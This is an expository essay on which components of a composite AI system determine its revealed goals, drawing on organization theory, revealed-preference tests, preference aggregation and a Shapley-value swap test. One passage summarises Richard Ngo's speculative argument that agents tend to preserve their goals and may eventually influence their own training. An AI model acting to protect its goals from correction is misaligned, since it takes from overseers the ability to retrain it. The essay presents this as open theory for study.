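# Which Subsystems Set the Revealed Goals of a Composite AI System

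## How organizations acquire goals, and how AI systems are built from parts

A composite AI system is one whose behaviour results from several distinguishable parts, called components. These include parts such as language models, agents that use tools, programs that score outputs, and routers that send a request to one model or another. Many AI products now have this form. A coding assistant may run a lead agent that hands pieces of a job to other agents, and a chatbot may pass each request through separate classifiers that look for misuse.

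The components of a composite AI system can have different objectives. For example, engineers may train one model to write answers that people like and another to flag dangerous requests. When these objectives conflict, it is unclear which one the system's behaviour serves. A system's revealed goals are the ranking of outcomes that best explains the whole system's choices, regardless of the goals stated by its makers or in its components' outputs. The problem is to find out which components determine that ranking.

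Few AI researchers have directly studied which subsystems set a composite AI system's revealed goals. Organization theorists, who research how firms, agencies and universities work, have studied a version of this problem for much longer. One of their answers is that an organization's goals are those of whoever controls its uncertainties, resources and final decisions. They developed that answer for groups of people, so applying it to software is an analogy that needs testing.

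### Where a firm's goals come from

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March rejected economists' long-standing treatment of the firm as a single decision maker with perfect knowledge and one aim, profit. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) quotes their starting point: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." On their view, a firm is a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who disagree. For example, the sales staff would like full warehouses so that no customer waits, while the finance department sees a full warehouse as idle money. Cyert and March thought that much conflict of this kind never gets resolved, and that a theory that requires consistent internal goals will therefore describe real firms badly.

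Cyert and March argue that such a coalition can act because of side payments, meaning whatever members receive in return for going along. A side payment may be money, authority, personal treatment or a commitment about policy. If every side payment were money, bargaining would only divide up a fixed sum, but a policy commitment changes what the organization will go on to do. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a majority of the faculty by promising to build the school around strategy and organizations instead of finance and accounting. The promise that wins their support also sets the school's new direction. Cyert and March therefore saw side payments as the central process by which an organization specifies its goals.

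On this view, managers cannot treat the firm as a simple instrument. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend more time managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world. They also expected that when departments hold different facts relevant to a decision, each department would slant its reports to push the decision its own way, and the people reading the reports would correct for the slant.

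This account explains how goals come out of bargaining, but not who wins. The sociologist James D. Thompson took up that question in *Organizations in Action* (1967). He argued that an organization's central problem is coping with uncertainty, because it needs some certainty to operate but cannot fully predict its environment. An organization with more sources of uncertainty has more positions of power. The dominant coalition is the set of members whose combined power lets them set the organization's goals.

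*The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) collects the numbered propositions in which Thompson set out the theory. Several concern who gets into the dominant coalition. The coalition grows with the number of areas in which the organization has to rely on judgment. A core technology is more likely to be represented in it if the technology works imperfectly, and specialists drop out when computation replaces judgment in their area. So a chemical company whose main process fails unpredictably should have engineers among the people who run it, but they may lose that role once the process can be run by fixed rules. Thompson also expected goals to change more often where technology and environment change quickly. Where power is widely spread, he held that the organization cannot act unless an inner circle emerges to conduct the coalition's business.

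In *Reducing Uncertainty*, Kamps and Pólos later rebuilt Thompson's argument in formal logic and derived his propositions as theorems from general assumptions that use only a few basic concepts. They also found that the propositions do not hold for "atomic" organizations, meaning those that are not complex. The derivation is good evidence that Thompson's reasoning is coherent, but whether actual firms satisfy the assumptions is an empirical question.

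A dominant coalition can also behave in ways that an average of its members' preferences would not predict. Levinthal and Pham (2024), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, simulated a firm whose divisions serve different markets and draw their power from what they contribute to profit. A ruling coalition stays in place because its preferred strategy improves its members' results, which adds to their power, and because the other divisions adapt their policies to that strategy until they too have reasons to keep it. But when markets shift, a small change in relative power can bring in a new coalition with a different strategy, so the firm changes direction abruptly, whereas an average would change gradually. In the simulation, these firms adapted faster than firms run by a well-meaning leader who tried to judge what was best for the whole, provided that the divisions' goals conflicted only mildly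 or moderately. Under strong conflict they adapted more slowly, because power became entrenched. These results depend on the model's assumption that a division's power follows its contribution to profit.

A third tradition, introduced by Hambrick and Mason (1984) in *Upper Echelons*, treats the organization as a reflection of its top managers. It opposes theories that managers hardly matter because inertia and outside pressure determine what a firm does. As Newcastle University's *Upper Echelons Theory* explains the argument, a strategic situation contains far more information than anyone can take in. Managers attend to part of it, notice part of what they attend to, and interpret what they notice in the light of their experience and values. They then choose based on that interpretation. Because it is hard to get executives to take psychological tests, researchers use age, education and career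 history as proxies. They have found, for example, that managers who came up through production or accounting stress efficiency, while those from marketing or research favour innovation and growth. The characteristics of the whole top team generally predict strategy better than those of the chief executive alone.

Hambrick and Mason claimed only that managers' backgrounds partly predict outcomes. Much of the evidence consists of statistical associations, so it is hard to tell whether a manager changed the firm's direction or the firm had already chosen a direction and hired a manager to suit it. Later researchers added the condition that managers affect the firm only where they have discretion, which is the range of actions open to them given their constraints.

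The three theories focus on different things: the bargain that holds the coalition together, the people who cope with uncertainty, and the people at the top. In a firm, the same people often negotiate the bargain, cope with uncertainty, and run the organization. In an AI system, an engineer can assign the corresponding jobs to separate components, and common designs separate them in different ways.

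### Three architectures

In the first common design an orchestrator divides a task, assigns the pieces and decides when the work is done, while workers carry out the pieces. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, describe a system of this kind in enough detail to follow its decisions. The orchestrator is a language model. It has a list of available workers, also language models, with a profile of each worker's abilities, cost and tools. Given a question, it goes through a loop:

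1. It proposes a milestone, an intermediate objective concrete enough to check.
2. It writes a plan that breaks the milestone into subtasks, names a worker for each, and records which subtasks need the output of which others.
3. The workers run, in parallel where no subtask is waiting for another.
4. The system combines their outputs into one result and adds it to the history.
5. The orchestrator either sets another milestone or stops and gives the final answer.

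If asked to compare two countries' energy policies, such an orchestrator might send two workers to gather figures, find a gap in their results, and set a new milestone to fill it, while the workers have access to only part of the process.

Liu and colleagues trained only the orchestrator, using reinforcement learning that rewarded decisions leading to correct answers, lower cost than the alternatives at the same point, and well-formed plans that ran. They left the workers unchanged and treated them as part of the environment. On seven benchmarks, the trained system beat the strongest competing methods by 0.7 to 3.8 points, and the orchestrator's policy transferred to sets of workers it had not encountered in training. Liu and colleagues list Claude Code's agent teams, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm as commercial products with the same general structure. *Claude Code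 Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how a lead agent in Claude Code delegates to teammates that research, debug and build at the same time.

The second design pairs a generator with a reward model, a model that scores outputs. Developers can use the scores to train the generator, in which case the finished product doesn't need to include the reward model. They can also keep the reward model in the running system as a selector, the component that picks the final output from candidates that others produced. WebGPT, a question-answering system that OpenAI presented in 2021, used its reward model as a selector. A version of GPT-3 searched the web and wrote answers. A reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers then scored each answer. In the strongest version of WebGPT, the generator wrote 64 answers to each question, and the system returned the one that the reward model scored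 highest.

A selector need not be a reward model. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers one method that samples several answers and takes a vote, and another that ranks the candidates and then fuses them into a new text. In the second method, the component that fuses the candidates produces the final output.

In the third design, specialist modules each evaluate the same situation, and an arbiter, which may be a model or a fixed rule, turns their evaluations into one action. In a simple mobile robot, for example, one module scores each possible turn by its distance from obstacles, another scores it by progress toward the destination, and the arbiter adds the scores and takes the best turn. A recent example is the set of safeguards around Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*,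 separate classifiers check for potential misuse in requests related to cybersecurity or to biology and chemistry. If they find none, Fable 5 answers. Otherwise, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers, the user gets a notice, and the rest of the conversation stays with Opus 4.8. The arbiter here is just the switching rule. Anthropic tuned the classifiers conservatively, accepting that they would sometimes flag harmless requests, and that tuning does much to determine how often the system switches away from the newer model.

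Real systems mix these designs, and an orchestrator's worker may itself contain a generator and a selector, so a component's job title is a poor guide to its influence on the system's goals. Chen and colleagues built a framework in which the user assigns each agent a team role and a degree of accountability, both borrowed from management theory. The user can change these assignments while keeping the method for combining the agents' work fixed. In their small experiments, moving the "accountable" label from one agent to another changed the results only when that method routed the final output through the accountable agent. They studied the quality of answers, not goals, but tracing the path of the output is also a practical way to find which components set a system's goals.

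### The argument in four premises

Transferred to composite AI systems, the idea from organization theory becomes an argument with four premises.

1. Goals can summarize the system's behaviour.
2. The system's components push toward different outcomes.
3. A component that controls uncertainty, resources or final selection moves the system's goals toward its own objective.
4. The component's discretion limits how far it can move them.

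If all four hold, a system's revealed goals should be closest to the objectives of the components that have such control and enough freedom to use it.

Premise 1 requires only that some reasonably stable ranking of outcomes fit the system's choices, so it does not contradict Cyert and March, who denied that a collectivity has goals in the way a person does. Premise 2 is needed because if every component ranked outcomes identically, it would make no difference which of them was in control.

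The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which combines control over uncertainty, resources, and the final selection. The premise could be true of one kind of control and false of another. The claim about uncertainty is Thompson's. The claim about resources owes most to Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who, as Levinthal and Pham recount, argued that the units that do most to maintain an organization's resources gain power in it. Control of the final selection is the closest software equivalent of the position of Hambrick and Mason's top managers. In an AI system, the three kinds of control might belong to a worker that alone reads the source documents, an orchestrator that allocates the computing budget, and a reward model that picks the answer.

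Premise 4 comes from the later work on managerial discretion. A reward model that can only choose between two nearly identical drafts can't change the system's goals much, even if its choice is final.

The analogy between organizations and AI systems might fail in at least three ways. First, the components of an AI system can be copies of one model, in which case any difference in what they push toward must come from their instructions, their information or their place in the system. Second, components are easy to replace. In the framework of Chen and colleagues, a team is a configuration file, and swapping one member's model leaves the rest of the design unchanged, whereas a department in a firm has some of its power because it is hard to do without. Third, a component need not want anything. A threshold in a switching rule does not bargain, form alliances or distort its reports to protect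 its budget, so Cyert and March's side payments have no clear counterpart there. For such a component, "its own objective" can only mean the quantity that its scores or decisions track.

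## What it means for a composite system to have revealed goals

The argument's first premise is that goals can summarize what a composite system does. Economists have studied the same problem for shoppers by testing whether a person's purchases, given the prices, are consistent with maximizing something. These tests use only the choices and the options, so they work as well for a household or a piece of software as for one person.

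### A test for consistent choices

If a buyer picks one bundle of goods when another costs no more, the choice reveals that the chosen bundle is at least as good for that buyer. If the rejected bundle was cheaper, the buyer could have taken it and had money left over. The chosen bundle must therefore be strictly better, if more is better than less.

A hypothetical research system spends a budget on web searches and fact checks. On Monday, a search costs $1 and a check costs $2. The system buys one search and two checks for $5, although two searches and one check would have cost $4. On Tuesday, the prices swap, and the system buys two searches and one check for $5, although Monday's bundle would have cost $4. If more searches and more checks are always better for the system, Monday's choice implies that it strictly prefers Monday's bundle to Tuesday's, and Tuesday's choice implies the reverse.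 No such ranking can explain both choices.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out cycles of this kind, whatever their length. A record of purchases violates GARP if the choices rank one bundle at least as high as a second, the second at least as high as a third, and so on to a last bundle ranked strictly above the first. Anyone who maximizes a utility function that increases with every good satisfies GARP, because a cycle would require some bundle to have more utility than itself. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967, that any finite record of purchases satisfying GARP fits some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, 2024).

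The proof shows how to build the function. Write x_t for the bundle bought at time t and p_t for the prices. If the record has no forbidden cycle, there are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t).

Here u_t is the utility of purchase t, and λ_t is roughly what an extra dollar was worth at that time. Linear programming can find these numbers. The utility function U(x) = min_t [u_t + λ_t p_t · (x − x_t)], defined for each bundle x, then explains every purchase.

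Without the assumption that more is better, a utility function that gives all outcomes the same value would fit any record, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, so saying that a system has goals would rule nothing out. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many utility functions may fit the same finite data, so passing the test doesn't identify a single set of goals.

Real systems will often fail by a little, and economists measure how badly with the critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, they count a bundle as rejected only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent, then find the largest e at which the violations disappear. The research system scores 0.8 because the bundle it turned down each day cost four fifths of what it spent. However, the index can equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

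Most AI systems choose between answers or actions that have no prices. Marcel Richter proved a related theorem in 1966 that covers choices from menus. It replaces GARP with another no-cycle condition, which *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) calls the congruence axiom. A system that always picks a over b, b over c, and c over a violates this axiom.

### How consistent modules can make an inconsistent system

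A system can fail in just this way when each of its parts would pass. Suppose a coding system has three candidate repairs for a bug, a, b and c. One module ranks them by speed, another by readability and a third by security:

| Module | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | a | b | c |
| Readability | b | c | a |
| Security | c | a | b |

The arbiter compares repairs two at a time and picks the one that most modules vote for. Repair a beats b with the votes of the speed and security modules, b beats c with the votes of speed and readability, and c beats a with the votes of readability and security. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in the eighteenth century. Each module has clear goals, but no ranking of the three repairs fits the system's pairwise choices, so the system has no revealed goals over those choices.

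If the system must settle on one repair, the order of the votes decides which. If it votes first between a and b, then between the winner and c, it ends up with c. Starting with b and c leads to a, and starting with c and a leads to b. Each module gets its favourite under one of the three orders, so a component that sets the order controls the result without casting a vote. If the order never changes, a tester who always offers all three repairs will see the same choice every time and may conclude that the system is consistent. Any claim about revealed goals must therefore state the range of choices it covers.

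Cycles can be uncommon. If three modules each ranked three options independently and uniformly at random, majority voting would produce a cycle one time in eighteen. Modules in a real system don't rank options at random, so this figure shows only that a majority rule can often look coherent.

### When the whole does have goals

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), the economist John Harsanyi gave conditions under which a group's goals are a weighted sum of its members' goals. They concern lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached:

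- Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too.

If all three hold, the group's utility for any outcome x is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + a constant,

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utilities and w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights. These conditions still allow negative weights. A group that always did the opposite of what its only member preferred would meet them. To rule that out, one adds that the group must prefer one lottery to another whenever some member does and no member objects.

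Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors repaired it. The proof uses simple linear algebra, with each member's utilities for the available outcomes in one column and the group's utilities in another. If the group's column were not a weighted sum of the members' columns plus a constant, there would be two lotteries that every member valued equally but the group did not.

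The philosophical assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem are substantial for an engineered system, because the theorem assumes that the group already has consistent preferences over lotteries. Harsanyi himself described them as "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994). The coding system with its majority vote lacks consistent preferences, but an arbiter that adds up scores has them, and its weights are written in the code.

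Suppose the coding system's arbiter adds weighted scores instead of counting votes. Each module gives 2 points to its best repair, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the worst, and the arbiter weights speed at 0.4, readability at 0.35 and security at 0.25. Repair a gets 1.05, b gets 1.10 and c gets 0.85, so the system now ranks b first, then a, then c, without a cycle. Speed has the largest weight, but the system chooses the repair that readability ranks first. The weights are meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, because doubling a module's scores and halving its weight leaves every choice the same.

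The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities, and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that it fails when members' probabilities differ. This is a serious restriction for composite AI systems, whose components often have different information. Small violations of the unanimity condition matter less. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the group nearly respects its members' unanimous preferences, its utility is nearly a weighted sum of theirs.

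Fixed weights are often unrealistic for people, and the collective household model from family economics does without them. Pierre-André Chiappori introduced the model in 1988, and he and Martin Browning generalized it ten years later. It assumes that household members with different preferences reach an efficient outcome, meaning that no affordable alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. The household then behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the weights can change with prices and with what Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, call distribution factors. These are circumstances, such as divorce law, that affect choices only by changing the members' power. Studies of household spending find that the weights change.

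A household whose members' weights in its decisions shift can violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), even if every member is consistent and nobody wastes anything. A routing rule that sends some requests to a different model resembles an extreme case of this shift, since one model's weight can go from 1 to 0 between two requests.

Data can contradict even a model with movable weights. *The collective model of household consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2005) shows that, for a household of two, this requires at least three goods and three observations. With only two observations, the model can always fit the data by putting a different member in charge each time. The research system's purchases on Monday and Tuesday, which no single increasing utility function can explain, therefore fit two components that took turns.

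Their example of a contradiction has three goods and three shopping trips:

| Trip | Prices | Quantities bought | Cost | Cost of the other two bundles together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 8, 2, 1 | 45 | 43 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 5 | 2, 1, 8 | 45 | 43 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 2 | 1, 8, 2 | 45 | 43 |

The first two trips imply that each member prefers one of those two bundles to the third bundle. On the third trip, the household could have bought both of the earlier bundles, satisfied both members and had money left over. Because it didn't, no pair of efficient members can account for all three trips, even if the balance of power between them shifts.

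Inferring members' weights from a household's choices is harder. Chiappori and Ekeland proved that in general infinitely many combinations of preferences and weights produce the same purchases. More can be inferred if each member is the only one to consume some good. If the household shares all its other goods, its choices then generally determine both the preferences and the weights. If members consume everything privately, the choices leave some details undetermined but still show who gains from a change in prices or income.

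A tester could look for outcomes that affect only one component's objective, such as a robot's battery level if only one module scores it. AI developers can often do better by recording each module's scores directly. But they can't assume the system is efficient, because an engineer could write an arbiter that picks an action even when every module scored another one higher.

### False beliefs, lack of skill and the goals of a scorer

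A ranking can fit a system's choices perfectly and still be a poor guide to its goals. A travel assistant that keeps booking expensive flights may have an objective that favours them, perhaps because the company earns commission. Or a worker may be supplying out-of-date prices that make those flights look cheap, or the assistant may be unable to operate the search filter that would show cheaper ones. All three cases would produce the same record of bookings, and that record might contain no cycles.

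Intervening is one way to tell these explanations apart. If giving the assistant fresh prices changes its bookings, a false belief was at least partly responsible. If moving the cheap flights to the top of the list changes its bookings, the assistant lacked the skill to find those flights. If neither changes the bookings, a goal becomes the more likely explanation.

Without interventions, beliefs and goals can be impossible to separate. Suppose a safeguard blocks a request when the probability of misuse multiplied by the harm exceeds 8. One version estimates the probability at 2% and the harm at 500, while another estimates 20% and 50, so both get 10 and block the request. If the second version's probability estimates are always ten times higher and its harm estimates ten times lower, the two versions block exactly the same requests despite having different beliefs and goals. To tell them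 apart, an engineer would have to inspect the probability estimates or compare them with actual rates of misuse.

In a composite system, the belief and the goal may also come from different components. The travel assistant's selector might choose the option with the lowest listed price while a worker gets the prices wrong. Replacing the worker would change what the system books without changing any component's objective. So a fair comparison of how components affect a system's goals has to hold their competence fixed.

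It is most useful to define a component's goal as the objective its makers built it to serve or its prompt specifies. By this definition, the selector has the goal of a low price, even though it is only a formula. A reward model trained on people's choices between answers has the goal of giving higher scores to the answers people prefer. If it also gives extra points for length, that is an error in the component and not part of its goal. The whole system may still end up favouring long answers, in which case its revealed goals include something that no component's objective contains. The definition is also practical, because an experimenter can change a prompt or a training objective and see whether the system's choices change accordingly.

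Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, also take a component's utility from its training objective. They study hypothetical subagents inside a single network. Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to the text in its data, so they define a subagent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. The composite's utility is a weighted sum of these, as in Harsanyi's theorem. They ask whether every subagent can do better under the composite's probabilities than under its own. Two subagents with different probabilities can both gain when there are three or more possible outcomes, but not when there are only two.

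These theorems are about a formal model, and its central definition is open to question because a system can give an outcome a high probability without having that outcome as a goal. For example, a weather model may give a storm a high probability, but its objective is to forecast accurately, not to cause storms.

### Coalitions of goals, or one maximizer

Richard Ngo, one of the three, argues more informally in *Coalitional agency* that a single intelligent agent may itself be a coalition. An agent usually has reason to preserve its goals, because it will stop pursuing them if they change. But its concepts change as it learns. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose highest goal is for their soul to reach heaven, and who later concludes that souls don't exist. The believer has to drop the goal or find a reasonable substitute, such as avoiding torture while alive. Ngo thinks that agents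 will therefore both protect their old goals and rework them into a more systematic set. The argument makes three assumptions:

1. One can treat an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests.
2. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they develop.
3. Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect the goals' bargaining positions and how easily they can make binding agreements.

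If these conditions hold, a goal that gained influence early could keep that influence even after much more capable subagents had developed. The agent's final goals would depend heavily on its initial state.

Ngo calls the idea speculative and raises objections to each assumption. It is doubtful that subagents, especially low-level ones, understand their situation. Training may change an AI's goals whatever its subagents "agree" on, although Ngo expects that AIs will eventually be able to influence their own training, for example by creating the data. Without outside enforcement, it is unclear why a later version of an agent would keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage and was made by an earlier, less intelligent version. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past promises can't expect its future self to keep its present ones.

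In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that subagents who can make contracts will tend to merge into a single utility maximizer. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite. In their example, John and David share a pizza and get several random offers to swap it for another. Either of them can veto a swap. Their utilities are:

| Person | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
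|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom. No utility function fits this, because if "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would have to be equal too. The pair lacks a single ranking because its preferences are incomplete, not because they are cyclic.

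Now suppose John and David sign a contract before the offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Each promise takes effect at random, with probabilities chosen so that anchovy stays as common as before. If the contract moves 10% of cases from mushroom to anchovy and another 10% from anchovy to pepperoni, the net effect is to move 10% from mushroom to pepperoni. Each gains 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar opportunity exists wherever preferences have this sort of gap, so that only a utility maximizer has no reason to change.

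They present this as a sketch that needs a more rigorous treatment. It assumes that the contract is binding and that John and David agree on how likely each offer is. If they disagree, there may be no contract that both like. They could, however, bet on their disagreement, which would shift influence toward whoever predicted better. Oddly, in the basic version the two plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade.

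The two views differ most over what an agreement can achieve. Wentworth and Lorell use chance to decide which preferences the pair will have, and the pair then maximizes one utility function. Ngo cites Scott Garrabrant's arguments that the result of bargaining need not obey the axioms of expected utility. Two parties who want the same indivisible thing might prefer a coin toss to either outright result, because the toss is fair. An expected-utility maximizer can't strictly prefer a toss between two outcomes to both of them, so Harsanyi's theorem wouldn't apply to a coalition that valued fairness this way.

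Most components of present AI systems don't sign contracts or remember promises, so neither argument applies to them directly. Wentworth and Lorell also mention that a designer or a training process could complete the preferences in advance. That suggests that a composite system whose developers train all the parts together should behave more like a single maximizer than a system assembled from separate models and a voting rule would, though this is an inference from their argument, not an experimental result. Even a complete merger would leave open whose goals the merged system served. Wentworth and Lorell treat that as a bargaining problem, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights.

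## What it means for a component to dominate, and how to measure it

A component's goal influence is how far a composite AI system's revealed goals move when someone changes that component's objective and holds its competence fixed. Experiments that make this change can help measure how much weight each component's objective carries. A component dominates if it has much more goal influence than the others over a stated range of situations. The range matters because influence can vary by situation. For example, a misuse classifier may almost entirely determine how a chatbot handles questions about viruses but have no effect on how it handles questions about recipes.

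Other properties are easy to mistake for goal influence. A component may do most of the system's work, raise its success rate or have permission to take important actions, yet have little effect on which outcomes the system favours. The clearest example comes from a technique for making language models faster.

### A component that does most of the work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every possible token a probability, and the software draws one. This is slow with a large model, which has to run in full for every token. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced a faster method, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in a single run. Checking is faster than writing because the drafted tokens are already there,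 so the large model can work on every position at once.

Write p(x) for the probability that the large model gives to token x, and q(x) for the draft model's probability. The procedure has four steps:

1. The draft model draws several tokens in a row, each from its own distribution q.
2. Going from left to right, the system accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). It always keeps a token that the large model considers at least as likely as the draft model does, and it sometimes rejects a token that the draft model overrates.
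3. At the first rejection, the system throws away the remaining guesses and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The replacement is therefore always a token that the draft model underrates.
4. If the system accepts every guess, it draws one more token from the large model's distribution.

The output then has exactly the large model's distribution. A token x can appear at a given position either as an accepted guess or as a replacement. The probability that the draft model proposes x and the system accepts it is

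q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

The total probability of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of these terms over all tokens, which equals the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens. That sum is also the number by which one divides to turn max(0, p − q) into probabilities in step 3, so it cancels. The probability that x appears as a replacement is therefore max(0, p(x) − q(x)), and the two routes together give

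min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

The draft model's probabilities no longer appear in the result. The same reasoning applies at each later position, given the text so far, and therefore to whole texts.

Suppose the next word must be "yes" or "no". The large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and the draft model gives it 0.9. The draft model proposes "yes" 90% of the time, and the system accepts two thirds of those proposals, or 60% of all cases. The draft model proposes "no" the other 10% of the time, and the system always accepts it. In the remaining 30% of cases, the system replaces "yes" with "no". The output is therefore "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, as if the large model had worked alone, although the draft model supplied the word 70% of the time.

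In one of Leviathan and colleagues' examples, the large model ran only nine times to produce a 38-token sentence. Each run adds one token from the large model, so the draft model, about a sixteenth of the large model's size, wrote roughly three quarters of the sentence. The guarantee holds for any draft model, even one that picks tokens at random, but a poor one makes the system slower because the large model rejects more of its guesses.

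Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) developed the method independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. They state that it preserves the distribution "within hardware numerics", because real hardware rounds numbers. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, tested this on a laptop with a draft model of 0.5 billion parameters and a target of 1.5 billion, generating about 9,200 tokens with speculative decoding and as many with the target model alone, then comparing how often each token appeared. The difference was small enough that chance alone would produce a larger one about 98% of the time. When both methods always took the most likely token, they produced identical text for all five prompts.

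So the draft model can write most of the text and have no goal influence over it. If someone retrained it to favour insecure code, the system would write insecure code exactly as often as before, but more slowly. Because the draft model affects speed, its influence is no longer zero if a time limit cuts answers short or if the outcomes under study include the cost of computing. A claim about goal influence therefore has to name the outcomes as well as the situations.

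The result also depends on the exact acceptance rule. According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), a simpler variant is also widely used, in which the replacement after a rejection is drawn from the large model's ordinary distribution p instead of the corrected one. This small code change gives the draft model some influence over the output. In the yes-or-no example, "yes" comes out 78% of the time. Accepted guesses contribute 60%, and the rest comes from 60% of the 30% of cases that end in rejection.

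*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) works out how several looser rules change the output. One family of rules produces the mixture λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x), where λ is between 0 and 1 and the draft model's weight is 1 − λ. With λ at 0.5, "yes" would come out 75% of the time. Another family accepts any proposed token to which the large model gives a high enough probability. If both "yes" and "no" qualify, "yes" comes out 90% of the time, the same as from the draft model alone. The large model still checks every token, but it determines only which tokens are acceptable.

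These looser rules can also make answers worse. In tests with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, a list-based rule scored 69.8% on a set of mathematics problems, while exact checking with the matching list scored 76.1%. Leviathan and colleagues proposed a milder relaxation that allows the draft model some influence but sets a known limit on it, by capping how far the draft model can raise a token's probability. With a cap of ten times, a token that the large model gives a one-in-a-thousand chance can't rise above one in a hundred. In their translation example, this cap raised the speedup from 2.5 to 5 times.

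### The swap test

Few systems have a rule simple enough for a proof of this kind. For the others, a swap test measures goal influence directly. An experimenter changes one component's objective, leaves its competence and the rest of the system unchanged, and records how the system's choices between conflicting outcomes shift.

Consider an invented system with two components, A and B. The experimenter can instruct each of them to favour either safety (S) or low cost (C). The system then faces a fixed set of choices in which the safe option costs more, and the experimenter counts how often it takes the safe one:

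| A's objective | B's objective | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 0.9 |
| Safety | Cost | 0.8 |
| Cost | Safety | 0.3 |
| Cost | Cost | 0.1 |

Switching both components from cost to safety raises the share by 0.8. One can divide this increase between them by averaging the effect of each switch over the other component's two settings. Switching A adds 0.7 when B favours cost and 0.6 when B favours safety, an average of 0.65. Switching B adds 0.2 when A favours cost and 0.1 when A favours safety, an average of 0.15. The two averages add up to 0.8. A has more than four times as much goal influence as B, so A can reasonably be said to dominate over these choices.

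The averages are Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced them in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. For n components, component i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other components. In a swap test, v(S) is the share of safe choices when the components in S favour safety and all the others favour cost. The formula is equivalent to switching the components one at a time, noting how much each switch adds, and averaging over all possible orders. The shares always add up to the whole difference.

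An average can hide how the components interact. Suppose the system above chose safely 90% of the time when both components favoured safety and 10% of the time otherwise. Each component's share would be 0.4. The shares would be the same if the system chose safely 90% of the time when at least one component favoured safety and 10% of the time when neither did. But if one component stopped favouring safety while the other still did, the rate of safe choices would fall to 10% in the first case and stay at 90% in the second. Predicting what happens when one component goes wrong therefore requires the rate for each of the four combinations.

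Holding competence fixed is the hardest part. An instruction to save money might also make a language model reason less carefully, so the system's choices would change for two reasons. One check is to run both versions on tasks where the safe option is also the cheap one. Equally competent versions should do equally well there. Using the same model with two different prompts is usually better than replacing one model with another. If the component is a scoring formula, the experimenter can change it without this check.

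The two changes in objective must also be comparable in size. Telling A to ignore cost while telling B to give safety slightly more attention would make A look powerful whatever the system's design. The experimenter also needs enough trials. With 100 independent choices for each row of the table, B's share of 0.15 would have a margin of error of about 0.07, so the test could show that B has some influence but would measure it only roughly.

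Developers also have to decide how long after changing a component's objective to measure the effect. If A's new objective changes what A sends to B, and B responds differently, B's response counts as part of A's influence. To measure the influence of a reward model that acts only during training, developers would have to repeat the training with a changed reward model, which takes far more resources than changing a prompt.

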